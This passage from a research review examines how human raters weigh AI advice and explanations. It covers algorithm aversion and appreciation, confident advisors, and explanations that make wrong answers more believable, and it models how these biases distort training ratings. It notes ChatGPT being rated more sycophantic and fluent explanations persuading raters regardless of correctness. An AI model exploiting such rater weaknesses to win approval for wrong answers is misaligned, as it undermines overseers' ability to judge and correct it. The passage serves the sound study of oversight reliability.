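| | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor | Accurate advisor | Inaccurate advisor |
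|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Feedback for sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With free feedback, the advisor's accuracy influenced participants, and the effect of confidence was not statistically significant. Without feedback, this pattern reversed, and participants moved almost all the way to a confident advisor's estimate whether it was right or wrong. They rated the credibility of a confident and accurate advisor at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but gave the advice about the same weight in both cases. Raters' stated trust in an answer could therefore understate how much it has influenced them.

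Selling the feedback did not solve the problem, because participants seldom bought it. They accepted about 22% of the offers, and 56% of participants never bought any. Out of five chances, they bought feedback an average of 0.63 times with a confident advisor, when they arguably needed it more, and 1.58 times with a hesitant one. Those who bought none gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and hesitant advice 0.42, while those who bought some gave both about 0.68. This comparison between buyers and non-buyers is less certain than the other results, because people who chose to pay for feedback may have been more careful to begin with.

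Using an advisor's record also takes some skill. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults lost faith in informants whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but children aged 5 and 6 did not. The children considered confidence and accuracy separately. Comparing the two requires keeping track of both at once, which a rater working under a time limit may not manage. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that a good reputation is probably easier to lose than to gain.

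People without feedback can still learn something about an advisor from how often the advisor agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, over hundreds of trials, with advice from four virtual advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Participants rated the more accurate advisors as more competent. This effect did not differ significantly between participants who heard a tone after each wrong answer and those who got no feedback. Among the 23 people without feedback, however, the effect by itself fell just short of statistical significance.

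The method works only if the person knows something and makes different mistakes from the advisor. On a question with two possible answers, and with independent errors, the two will agree at this rate:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In this formula only, a is the person's accuracy and b is the advisor's. Someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with the better advisors in 62% of trials and with the worse ones in 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement. Someone who is guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, and so learns nothing about their accuracy. If the advisor shares the person's errors, agreement overstates the advisor's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions in two further experiments. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter that partly replicates their work, reports that participants without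 feedback were more influenced by advisors who agreed with them more often, even when the advisors were equally accurate.

### What carries over to raters

Raters rarely find out which of their approvals were mistakes, so Sah's participants without feedback are probably the closest match. A rater who can search the web is more like the participants who could buy feedback, but spends time to get it. Both groups relied on the advisor's confidence, and that doesn't depend on the advice being about body weights or on participants being asked for a first guess. Raters would then believe a confident wrong answer more readily than a hesitant one, and check it less.

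The findings on witnesses should apply to AI answers only where raters can see errors. A rater who knows the correct date of an event may penalize a confident answer that gets it wrong more than a hesitant answer with the same mistake. This would discourage false confidence only about things raters can check.

Egocentric discounting and the effect of distance both require the rater to have an opinion of their own. Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the answer sounds 95% certain. The weight of advice is the fraction of that gap by which the rater's estimate moves. With a weight of 0.27, the rater ends at 48% and rejects the answer. With a weight of 0.39, the rater ends at 55% and approves it. A rater with no opinion starts at 50%, so any weight above zero leads to approval. Discounting makes people's estimates worse when the advisor is as good as they are,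 but it gives a rater some protection against a convincing error.

Some raters will have that protection even if nobody asks them for a first answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had students estimate the calories in 20 foods. In one experiment, with 89 participants, half knew which food they were judging and half saw only a letter such as "K". Everyone saw six other people's estimates without first giving their own. Those who knew the food gave more weight to some estimates than to others, and their final answers were 69 calories from the average of the six, compared with 43 for those who saw only a letter. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people who know what the question is about form a private view and favor the advice closest to it. A rater who knows something about the subject would probably do the same.

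The students who saw only a letter were also more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76, although they felt less sure of their answers. These students had six estimates from different people, whose errors partly canceled. A rater judging a single AI answer has nothing to average it with, so this result does not show that raters would do better without opinions of their own.

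## Whether people treat a machine's advice differently

Participants in these experiments thought most of their advisors were people, whereas raters usually know that a machine wrote the answers they are judging. Psychologists have found both algorithm aversion, which means giving the same advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation, which means giving it more. The findings of the best-known papers on the two reactions are more consistent than their titles suggest.

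### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw data on real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

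Three of the four groups began with 15 practice rounds and learned the student's true percentile after each one. Of these three, one saw the model's predictions, one made its own, and one did both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

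People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This held even for participants who saw both the model's and the human's predictions, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the human. Among people who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop was not statistically significant in the first airline study, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people.

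Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had no practice and 2.47 among those who had practiced alone, but this difference was not significant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

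High expectations may partly explain the aversion. In the larger airline study, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. But among participants who still thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, most chose it even after seeing it perform (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform).

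### Going by the label alone

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave all participants the same advice and varied only the description of its source. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off, and could revise their guess. Half read that an algorithm had produced the number, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses.

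Other participants predicted where songs would place on a music chart, or how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. In a repeat of the weight task, the human advisor was a single person instead of a group. The average weights of advice were:

| Task | Participants | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
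| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, one human advisor | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the repeat, another 52 people could choose their advisor, and 75% chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people's advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

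Logg and colleagues had 301 lay people and 70 US national security professionals estimate the weight in the photograph and the probabilities of three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. Lay people again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals did worse when it came from the algorithm, because they ignored more of it. Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants also discounted advice more. Logg's two groups differed in more than expertise, however. For example, almost all of the professionals were men, and they were older on average.

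People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. They calculated that the best weights would have been 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34.

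### Known errors and one's own judgment

The main difference between the two papers is that Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's studies preferred the model or were indifferent if they had not seen it perform. Raters seldom get feedback either, so they are usually closer to Logg's participants. But an error they see for themselves might make them suspicious of the model's next answers too.

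People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is another person's judgment or their own. When Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst's airline task without practice rounds, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own judgment. That preference cannot explain all of the distrust, because when Dietvorst and colleagues had 354 people choose between the model and another person, those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it than those who had not.

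People may not always react more strongly to a machine's record. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised participants' expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human. That fits poorly with Dietvorst's account, unless people react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a human's, but less strongly to its successes.

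Experience can also reverse a person's first preference. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 people. In four of them, participants repeatedly chose between lotteries with unknown odds and received advice from a human and an algorithm that sometimes disagreed. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the option that was better most of the time. These can be different options. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of winning $1 and a 10% chance of losing $20 usually beats not betting, but it loses an average of $1.10 per round.

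People already tend to prefer options that are better most of the time, and participants learned to favor whichever advisor reinforced this tendency, even if they had initially preferred the other. This often reversed their initial preference for the human or the algorithm. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was better most of the time. A rater might similarly come to trust a model that is usually right about small things, even if its rare errors are serious.

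People's stated preference for humans over algorithms can also change outside the laboratory. *On preferring people to algorithms* surveyed people in several countries and found that a strong majority preferred human decision-makers, but a short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points. People who had good past experiences with algorithms were more likely to prefer them, though this correlation does not show whether the experience or the preference came first.

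### The kind of task

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when the AI seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to require personalization, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks that meet both conditions.

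Preference was measured as d, the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations, with positive values favoring AI. Where both conditions held, d averaged 0.27. Otherwise it averaged −0.50, an aversion nearly twice as large. The preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behavior.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks these figures down after removing eight outliers:

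| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Failing either condition was enough to produce aversion, and failing both did not make it worse. But the results vary a lot within each category. For tasks that meet both conditions, the supplement's estimated range for 80% of true effects is −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies of such tasks should find mild aversion. Logg's attraction experiment also fits the pattern poorly. Predicting whom a particular stranger would like seems to require attention to the individual, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight.

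The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. If the account is right, aversion should have become rarer since then on tasks where AI now seems more capable than people, such as factual questions or programming. Raters would tend to favor AI on those tasks, but might still be biased against it when someone asks for advice about a marriage or a bereavement.

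### Language models as advisors

Newer experiments have used language models, which can argue for their advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

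Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). They also rated it as more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and reassured them more (d = 0.63). But participants' donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. This may be because the model and the humans suggested similar amounts when they suggested one (£36.70 and £35.90).

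The lack of an effect on donations is not very reassuring when people rate AI output for training, because their ratings become the training signal. The ratings in Maier's experiment also reflect more than attitudes to machines, since the model wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 64.5 for a human advisor, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Logg's participants, by contrast, saw the same number under two labels. Maier's experiment also can't show whether participants found bad advice as convincing as good advice, because a donation has no correct amount.

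The experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) comes closer to a rater's job. In it, 349 people judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, earning £0.50 for each right verdict. In one question, Robert has a free ticket to see Justin Bieber on the same night as a Beyoncé concert. He would pay up to £50 to see Beyoncé, and a ticket costs £40. How much must seeing Bieber be worth to Robert for him to choose it? Participants saw the answer £0, which is wrong because seeing Bieber means giving up a concert worth £10 more to him than its price.

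Some participants read that economists had given the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers, three of them correct and two wrong. Half of the participants had questions with clear mathematical answers ("objective") and half had questions that required more judgment, such as whether rent controls would ease a housing crisis ("subjective"). Antoniou reports approvals minus rejections, which correspond to these approval rates:

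| | No source given | Economists | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective questions | 34% | 44% | 45% |
| Subjective questions | 53% | 59% | 57% |

Participants approved about as many answers from AI as from economists. Naming either source raised approval by 10 to 12 percentage points on objective questions, while the differences on subjective questions were smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two sources. On objective questions, it rules out only gaps of more than 15 points. On subjective questions, Antoniou calculates that it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

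People with more general trust in algorithms approved more of the AI's answers, with the approval rate about 6 points higher for each step up a five-point trust scale. A second measure, trust in algorithms for six particular tasks, showed no significant relationship with approval. Antoniou does not report approvals of correct and wrong answers separately for each source, so the higher approval could have come from either kind of answer.

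### When a rater's attitude affects the rating

An attitude to machines matters least in the most common kind of training data, comparisons between two AI answers. In the rough model of a rater's choices, such an attitude adds a constant, s, to the score of every answer that the rater believes an AI wrote:

score = a × correctness + b × plausibility + s + noise

Appreciation makes s positive and aversion makes it negative. If an AI wrote both answers, s cancels out, as does a general readiness to approve, so a rater who admires AI is as likely to pick a plausible wrong answer as one who distrusts it.

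The cancellation fails if the attitude changes how the rater works. A rater who trusts machines might check less, which would lower a. With b at 0.8 and a wrong answer that is 2 units more plausible, halving a from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the wrong answer from 65% to 75%. The experiments by Dietvorst and Logg cannot show whether this happens, because participants had no way to check the advice before relying on it.

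If one answer comes from a person and the other from an AI, the rater's attitude toward AI, s, no longer cancels. When the two answers are equally plausible, a is 1 and s is 0.5, the rater prefers a wrong AI answer to a correct human one 38% of the time, and a wrong human answer to a correct AI one 18% of the time. Both figures would be 27% if s were zero. If the AI and the human are wrong equally often, the rater's overall error rate rises only from 27% to 28%, but about two thirds of the errors favor the AI. A developer who used such comparisons to test whether a model had overtaken human experts would therefore overestimate the model.

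Hiding the source may not solve this, because raters can guess it. Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether they were chatting with a person or a model, but only 64% of those chatting with a person believed it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that AI judges can also respond to the source.

When raters approve or reject single answers, an attitude to AI acts like a change in the acceptance threshold. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1, and that appreciation makes every answer seem 0.27 standard deviations more convincing, or aversion makes every answer seem 0.50 less convincing. These are the average effects from the meta-analysis, borrowed only for illustration, since they describe preferences between AI and humans rather than approvals. The rates would be:

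| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attitude | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Appreciation | 78% | 41% | 1 | −0.27 |
| Aversion | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.50 |

The averse rater approves about half as many wrong answers as the neutral one, but also rejects half of the correct ones. Neither attitude helps the rater tell correct answers from wrong ones. If every rater always had the same attitude, a reward model could still learn roughly the same ranking of answers. But attitudes differ between people, and a rater may become stricter after catching an obvious mistake, so an answer's chance of approval depends partly on who judges it and what that person has just read. A developer who trained a model only on approved answers would also train it on more wrong ones if the raters favored AI advice.

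Attitudes matter more directly when an AI assistant advises the rater, for example by pointing out possible errors. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct, and the assistant says 10%. If the rater gives this advice a weight of 0.30, the weight Logg's participants gave people's guesses in the first experiment, the rater's estimate falls to 52% and the rater accepts the answer. With the 0.45 they gave the algorithm, the estimate falls to 43% and the rater rejects it. Expert raters might ignore the assistant, as the national security professionals did, and others might stop using it after seeing it make a mistake, even if it was more accurate than they were.

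Whether it helps people to rely more on a machine's advice depends on how good the advice is. In Logg's weight-estimation task, people who relied more on the advice got closer to the truth because it was only a pound off. A later question asked whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, but a government did impose such sanctions on December 29. Anyone who had lowered their estimate to follow the advice ended up further from the truth.

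## Why an explanation makes an answer more believable

Most participants in the advice experiments saw an estimate without reasons, whereas raters usually read an answer with an argument for it. The argument may contain evidence that the answer is right. But explanations also raise belief in ways that depend little on evidence, so they make wrong answers more believable too.

### Supposing that a claim is true

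Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, had 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the cases showed no link between taking risks and doing well. Some students had to imagine that risk-takers make better firefighters and write down why that might be so. Others explained why risk-takers might do worse, or why risk-taking might make no difference, and a control group did math problems. Everyone then estimated the true correlation between risk-taking and success, from −1 to 1.

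| What the students explained | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers might do better | 0.65 |
| Why it might make no difference | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers might do worse | −0.17 |
| Two of these possibilities, one after the other | 0.26 to 0.33 |

The students knew that the relationship was hypothetical, but explaining it still changed what they believed. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler had reviewed earlier studies with similar results. He proposed that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. They neglect the alternatives while they do this, so the claim seems more believable than it should.

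Explaining a second possibility removed the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first. Students who explained two possibilities often mentioned a third in their written reasons, which suggests the exercise reminded them how many possibilities there were. A rater who compares two contradictory answers may get some of this benefit, but a rater who sees a single answer has to think of an alternative unprompted.

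Hirt and Markman's students wrote their own explanations, but raters read someone else's. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) tested whether reading an explanation is enough to make a claim more believable. They gave 130 people five claims, such as that quarantines ended the Black Death. Half also read an explanation for each claim. For the quarantine claim, it was that healthy people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. That describes how a quarantine might have worked but offers no evidence that it ended the plague. Average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them.

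In a later experiment with 959 people, the claims came from a character in a dialogue, who was either an expert or someone like a high school student. Average confidence was:

| | Claim alone | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is not an expert | 49% | 60% |
| Speaker is an expert | 65% | 70% |

A non-expert's claim with an explanation was almost as believable as an expert's claim without one. In a smaller experiment with 52 people, participants also rated the speaker as more reliable with an explanation (58%) than without one (45%). Tešić and Hahn infer that much of the effect on belief comes from this increase in perceived reliability, because people take the ability to explain something as a sign of knowing about it. That inference is often reasonable when the speaker is a person, but a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer.

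Tešić and Hahn used explanations that other people had already rated as good, and they did not compare true claims with false ones. They found that explanations raise belief, but they did not test whether explanations affect d′, a rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Participants overestimated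 their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Part of the drop may come from answering the same question twice. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, added a control group that copied out an irrelevant paragraph instead of explaining anything. That group's ratings also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who gave explanations. The illusion therefore still appeared when compared with a control group, but studies without one probably overestimate it.

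Meyers and colleagues also found that trying to explain one thing made people less sure of others. After explaining how a zipper works, for example, participants reported knowing less about how snow forms. This effect could limit the benefit of having raters restate an argument in their own words before they approve it. If failing to restate it only makes raters feel generally ignorant, they will become stricter with correct and wrong answers alike. Restating would raise d′, their ability to tell the two apart, only if they also noticed which step they couldn't reconstruct.

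These experiments mostly concern knowledge people already believed they had. A rater who has just read an explanation may be even more prone to the illusion, because the steps are fresh and seem familiar. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch an explanation tend to think they understand the mechanism when they only understand what happens.

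### Technical detail

Weisberg and colleagues published the best-known experiment on irrelevant detail in 2008. They described psychological findings and asked people how satisfying they found an explanation of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw these explanations with an added, irrelevant remark that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

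The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but novices and students found the bad ones more satisfying when they contained neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was included.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people. Adding neuroscience to explanations again raised their ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. The original study had found that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, but the replication found no evidence of this. Jargon lowers d′, the measure of how well raters tell good explanations from bad ones, only if it mainly helps the bad ones.

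The effect of adding neuroscience to an explanation also varies with the material. Väth and colleagues had used explanations of the curse of knowledge in classes since 2008, with 887 students in total. On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and only 0.28 with it, and the bad one −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction with an explanation than when they judged how convincing it was.

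The quality of the explanation mattered little, which is perhaps more worrying. On a scale from −3 to 3, the online participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts gave restatements a 2 or a 3.

A related claim, that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible, has not held up. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried and failed to build on the original finding, then repeated the experiment behind it ten times with nearly 2,000 people. They concluded that the image has little or no influence. Farah and Hook came to a similar view in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2013), so the added credibility seems to come from the words rather than the picture.

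Neuroscience may appeal to people because it sounds like a deeper level of explanation, because it is prestigious, or, as Tešić and Hahn suggest, because readers take it as a sign that the writer is an expert. Length also plays some part. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying, but according to Väth and colleagues, several studies have shown that length alone does not account for the appeal of neuroscience.

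### Simplicity

People also like explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Lombrozo tested whether they like them too much. Participants had to diagnose an alien that had two symptoms, which could come from one disease that caused both or from two diseases that caused one each. When the two possibilities were otherwise equal, participants preferred the single disease.

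Preferring the single-disease diagnosis can be sensible, since having two separate illnesses at once is often unlikely. But it depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 alien in 500 has the single disease and that 1 in 10 has each of the other two, independently. Then 1 in 100 has both of the others, which makes the two-disease diagnosis five times as likely. When Lombrozo told participants how common the diseases were, they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favored the two-disease diagnosis. Those who chose the single-disease diagnosis when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common that disease was. But participants could overcome the preference when the two-disease diagnosis was clearly more likely.

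The preference for simple explanations is less clear outside such puzzles. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes and even explanations that only added an empty label. Lombrozo counted causes in short, artificial cases, whereas everyday explanations with more causes may seem better informed. A rater could therefore favor one answer for its single cause and another for its detail, though neither feature shows that an answer is right.

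### Explanations from earlier AI systems

Before language models could write their own arguments, AI researchers mostly hoped that explanations would help people notice a system's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were while they judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation could be highlighting on the words that supported the AI's verdict, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

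Participants did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which raised both the hit rate and the false approval rate.

If explanations persuade people regardless of what the system did, an invented explanation might work as well as a real one. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, affected trust about as much as real ones. In Spillner and Ringe's own experiment, eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, heard 20 seconds of each and guessed whether it had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time, and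 could change their guesses.

Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. Spillner and colleagues produced these by choosing a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT explain why it pointed to a winner or a loser. One explanation included praise for the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI was supposedly given only the artist, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants who commented on the explanations pointed out this kind of mistake.

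The explanations did not make people follow the AI more often. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its prediction an average of 8% of the time. Those who saw explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI (−0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people answered those questions and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. Participants guessed before seeing any advice, and their guesses were better than the AI's, so they had good reason to keep them. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that raters who had not already formed an opinion could resist such explanations.

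An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with no help, with AI advice alone, or with advice and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse even though the advice was correct. These people also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own, apparently because they had learned to look for the wrong features. A rater who accepts a bad argument for a correct answer might likewise misjudge later answers on the same subject.

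### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued that explanations don't inevitably make people too trusting. They said people choose, more or less deliberately, whether to examine an explanation or just accept the answer. People have little reason to examine an explanation if that takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch.

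In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of mazes with the help of a simulated AI. The AI named an exit, and in some conditions it also showed its route. Someone who sees the route can check whether a wall blocks it, which in a large maze is far quicker than searching for an exit. In the hardest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the AI's choice. In easier mazes, where finding the exit took little effort, the route made no clear difference. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid more for a correct answer.

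The argument can be put as a simple rule. A rater who is certain to find any error by checking, and who cares only about pay and effort, should check when:

q × B > k

where q is how likely the rater thinks the answer is to be wrong, B is what the rater gains by catching an error, and k is the cost of checking. In Wen's experiment, B was $1.50, the difference in pay between a correct and a wrong verdict. Suppose a rater without a time limit thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Checking is then worth $0.45. If the rater values time at $15 an hour, reading the whole 15-minute story costs $3.75, so the rater will not do it. An explanation that points to a single decisive passage might cut the check to one minute, or $0.25, and then checking is worthwhile.

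But an explanation also affects q. If it convinces the rater that the chance of error is only 10%, checking is worth just $0.15, and the rater will skip even the one-minute check. The same explanation can make checking easier and seem less necessary, and whether the rater checks depends on which effect is larger. Sah's participants bought less feedback about confident advisors than about hesitant ones, much as this rule would predict.

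The account explains Bansal's results reasonably well. Highlighting "delicious" in a beer review saves the reader little work, because the reader still has to judge whether the rest of the review is positive. Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal's study, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps someone make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Even a faithful description of the AI's reasoning does not help with this unless it makes a mistake easier to see.

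Fok and Weld are pessimistic about how often an explanation lets people verify an answer. Mazes are unusually easy to verify, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Most decisions have no such proof. For example, quoting a song's lyrics can't prove that it won Eurovision, and listing a patient's symptoms can't prove that a treatment will work. Spillner and colleagues cite a related argument by Chen and colleagues that explanations help only when people know something that lets them judge the AI's reasoning. When an explanation can't prove the answer, a better one may do little except persuade raters.

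### Making people think first

Another approach is to change what people do before they read the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the recommendation and its explanation right away. Others had to decide for themselves first, or wait while the AI supposedly worked on its answer, or click to see the recommendation.

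These interruptions reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its rating software by asking raters what they liked would probably reject those designs. The interruptions also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

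Overreliance could also drop merely because people have become less willing to accept advice, right or wrong. For example, Spillner's participants, who also decided first, rejected most of the AI's corrections along with most of its mistakes.

Forcing people to think also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Someone who has no idea which foods contain carbohydrates gains little from a 30-second pause. Asking a rater to explain why a different answer could be right, as Hirt and Markman asked students to do, might be more useful because it gives the rater a specific alternative to look for. However, those students were estimating a correlation, and nobody was trying to persuade them of a particular value.

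### A reason to believe, or an aid to checking

Suppose a model outputs 418 for 17 × 24, which is wrong. Its explanation could be that it used the standard method and went over the result twice, which gives the rater a reason to believe the answer but nothing to check. Or the explanation could list the steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, and 340 + 78 = 418. This also looks competent, but a rater who checks the second step will find that 17 × 4 is 68 and reject the answer.

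The second explanation makes the answer easier to check because it divides the problem into steps that are easier than the whole, and the answer is right if every step is. The argument about the Belphins also had easy steps, but they did not establish the answer. A rater could have confirmed in seconds that each quotation appeared in the story, and might have felt more confident as a result, but the quotations were cherry-picked. Someone who had read the story would have seen from the same explanation where the model went wrong.

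Whether an explanation helps with checking therefore depends on the rater's knowledge and time as well as on the text. In the rough model of a rater's choices, an explanation that only gives the rater a reason to believe adds to an answer's plausibility, whether the answer is right or wrong, while one that helps the rater check the answer raises a, the weight of correctness. A rater who skims the two explanations of 17 × 24 might find them equally good, and would then approve 418 in either case.

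## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Several recent experiments have tested how explanations written by language models affect people's judgment. The discrimination (d′) and acceptance threshold (c) values below are new calculations from the papers' published rates.

### Hard factual questions

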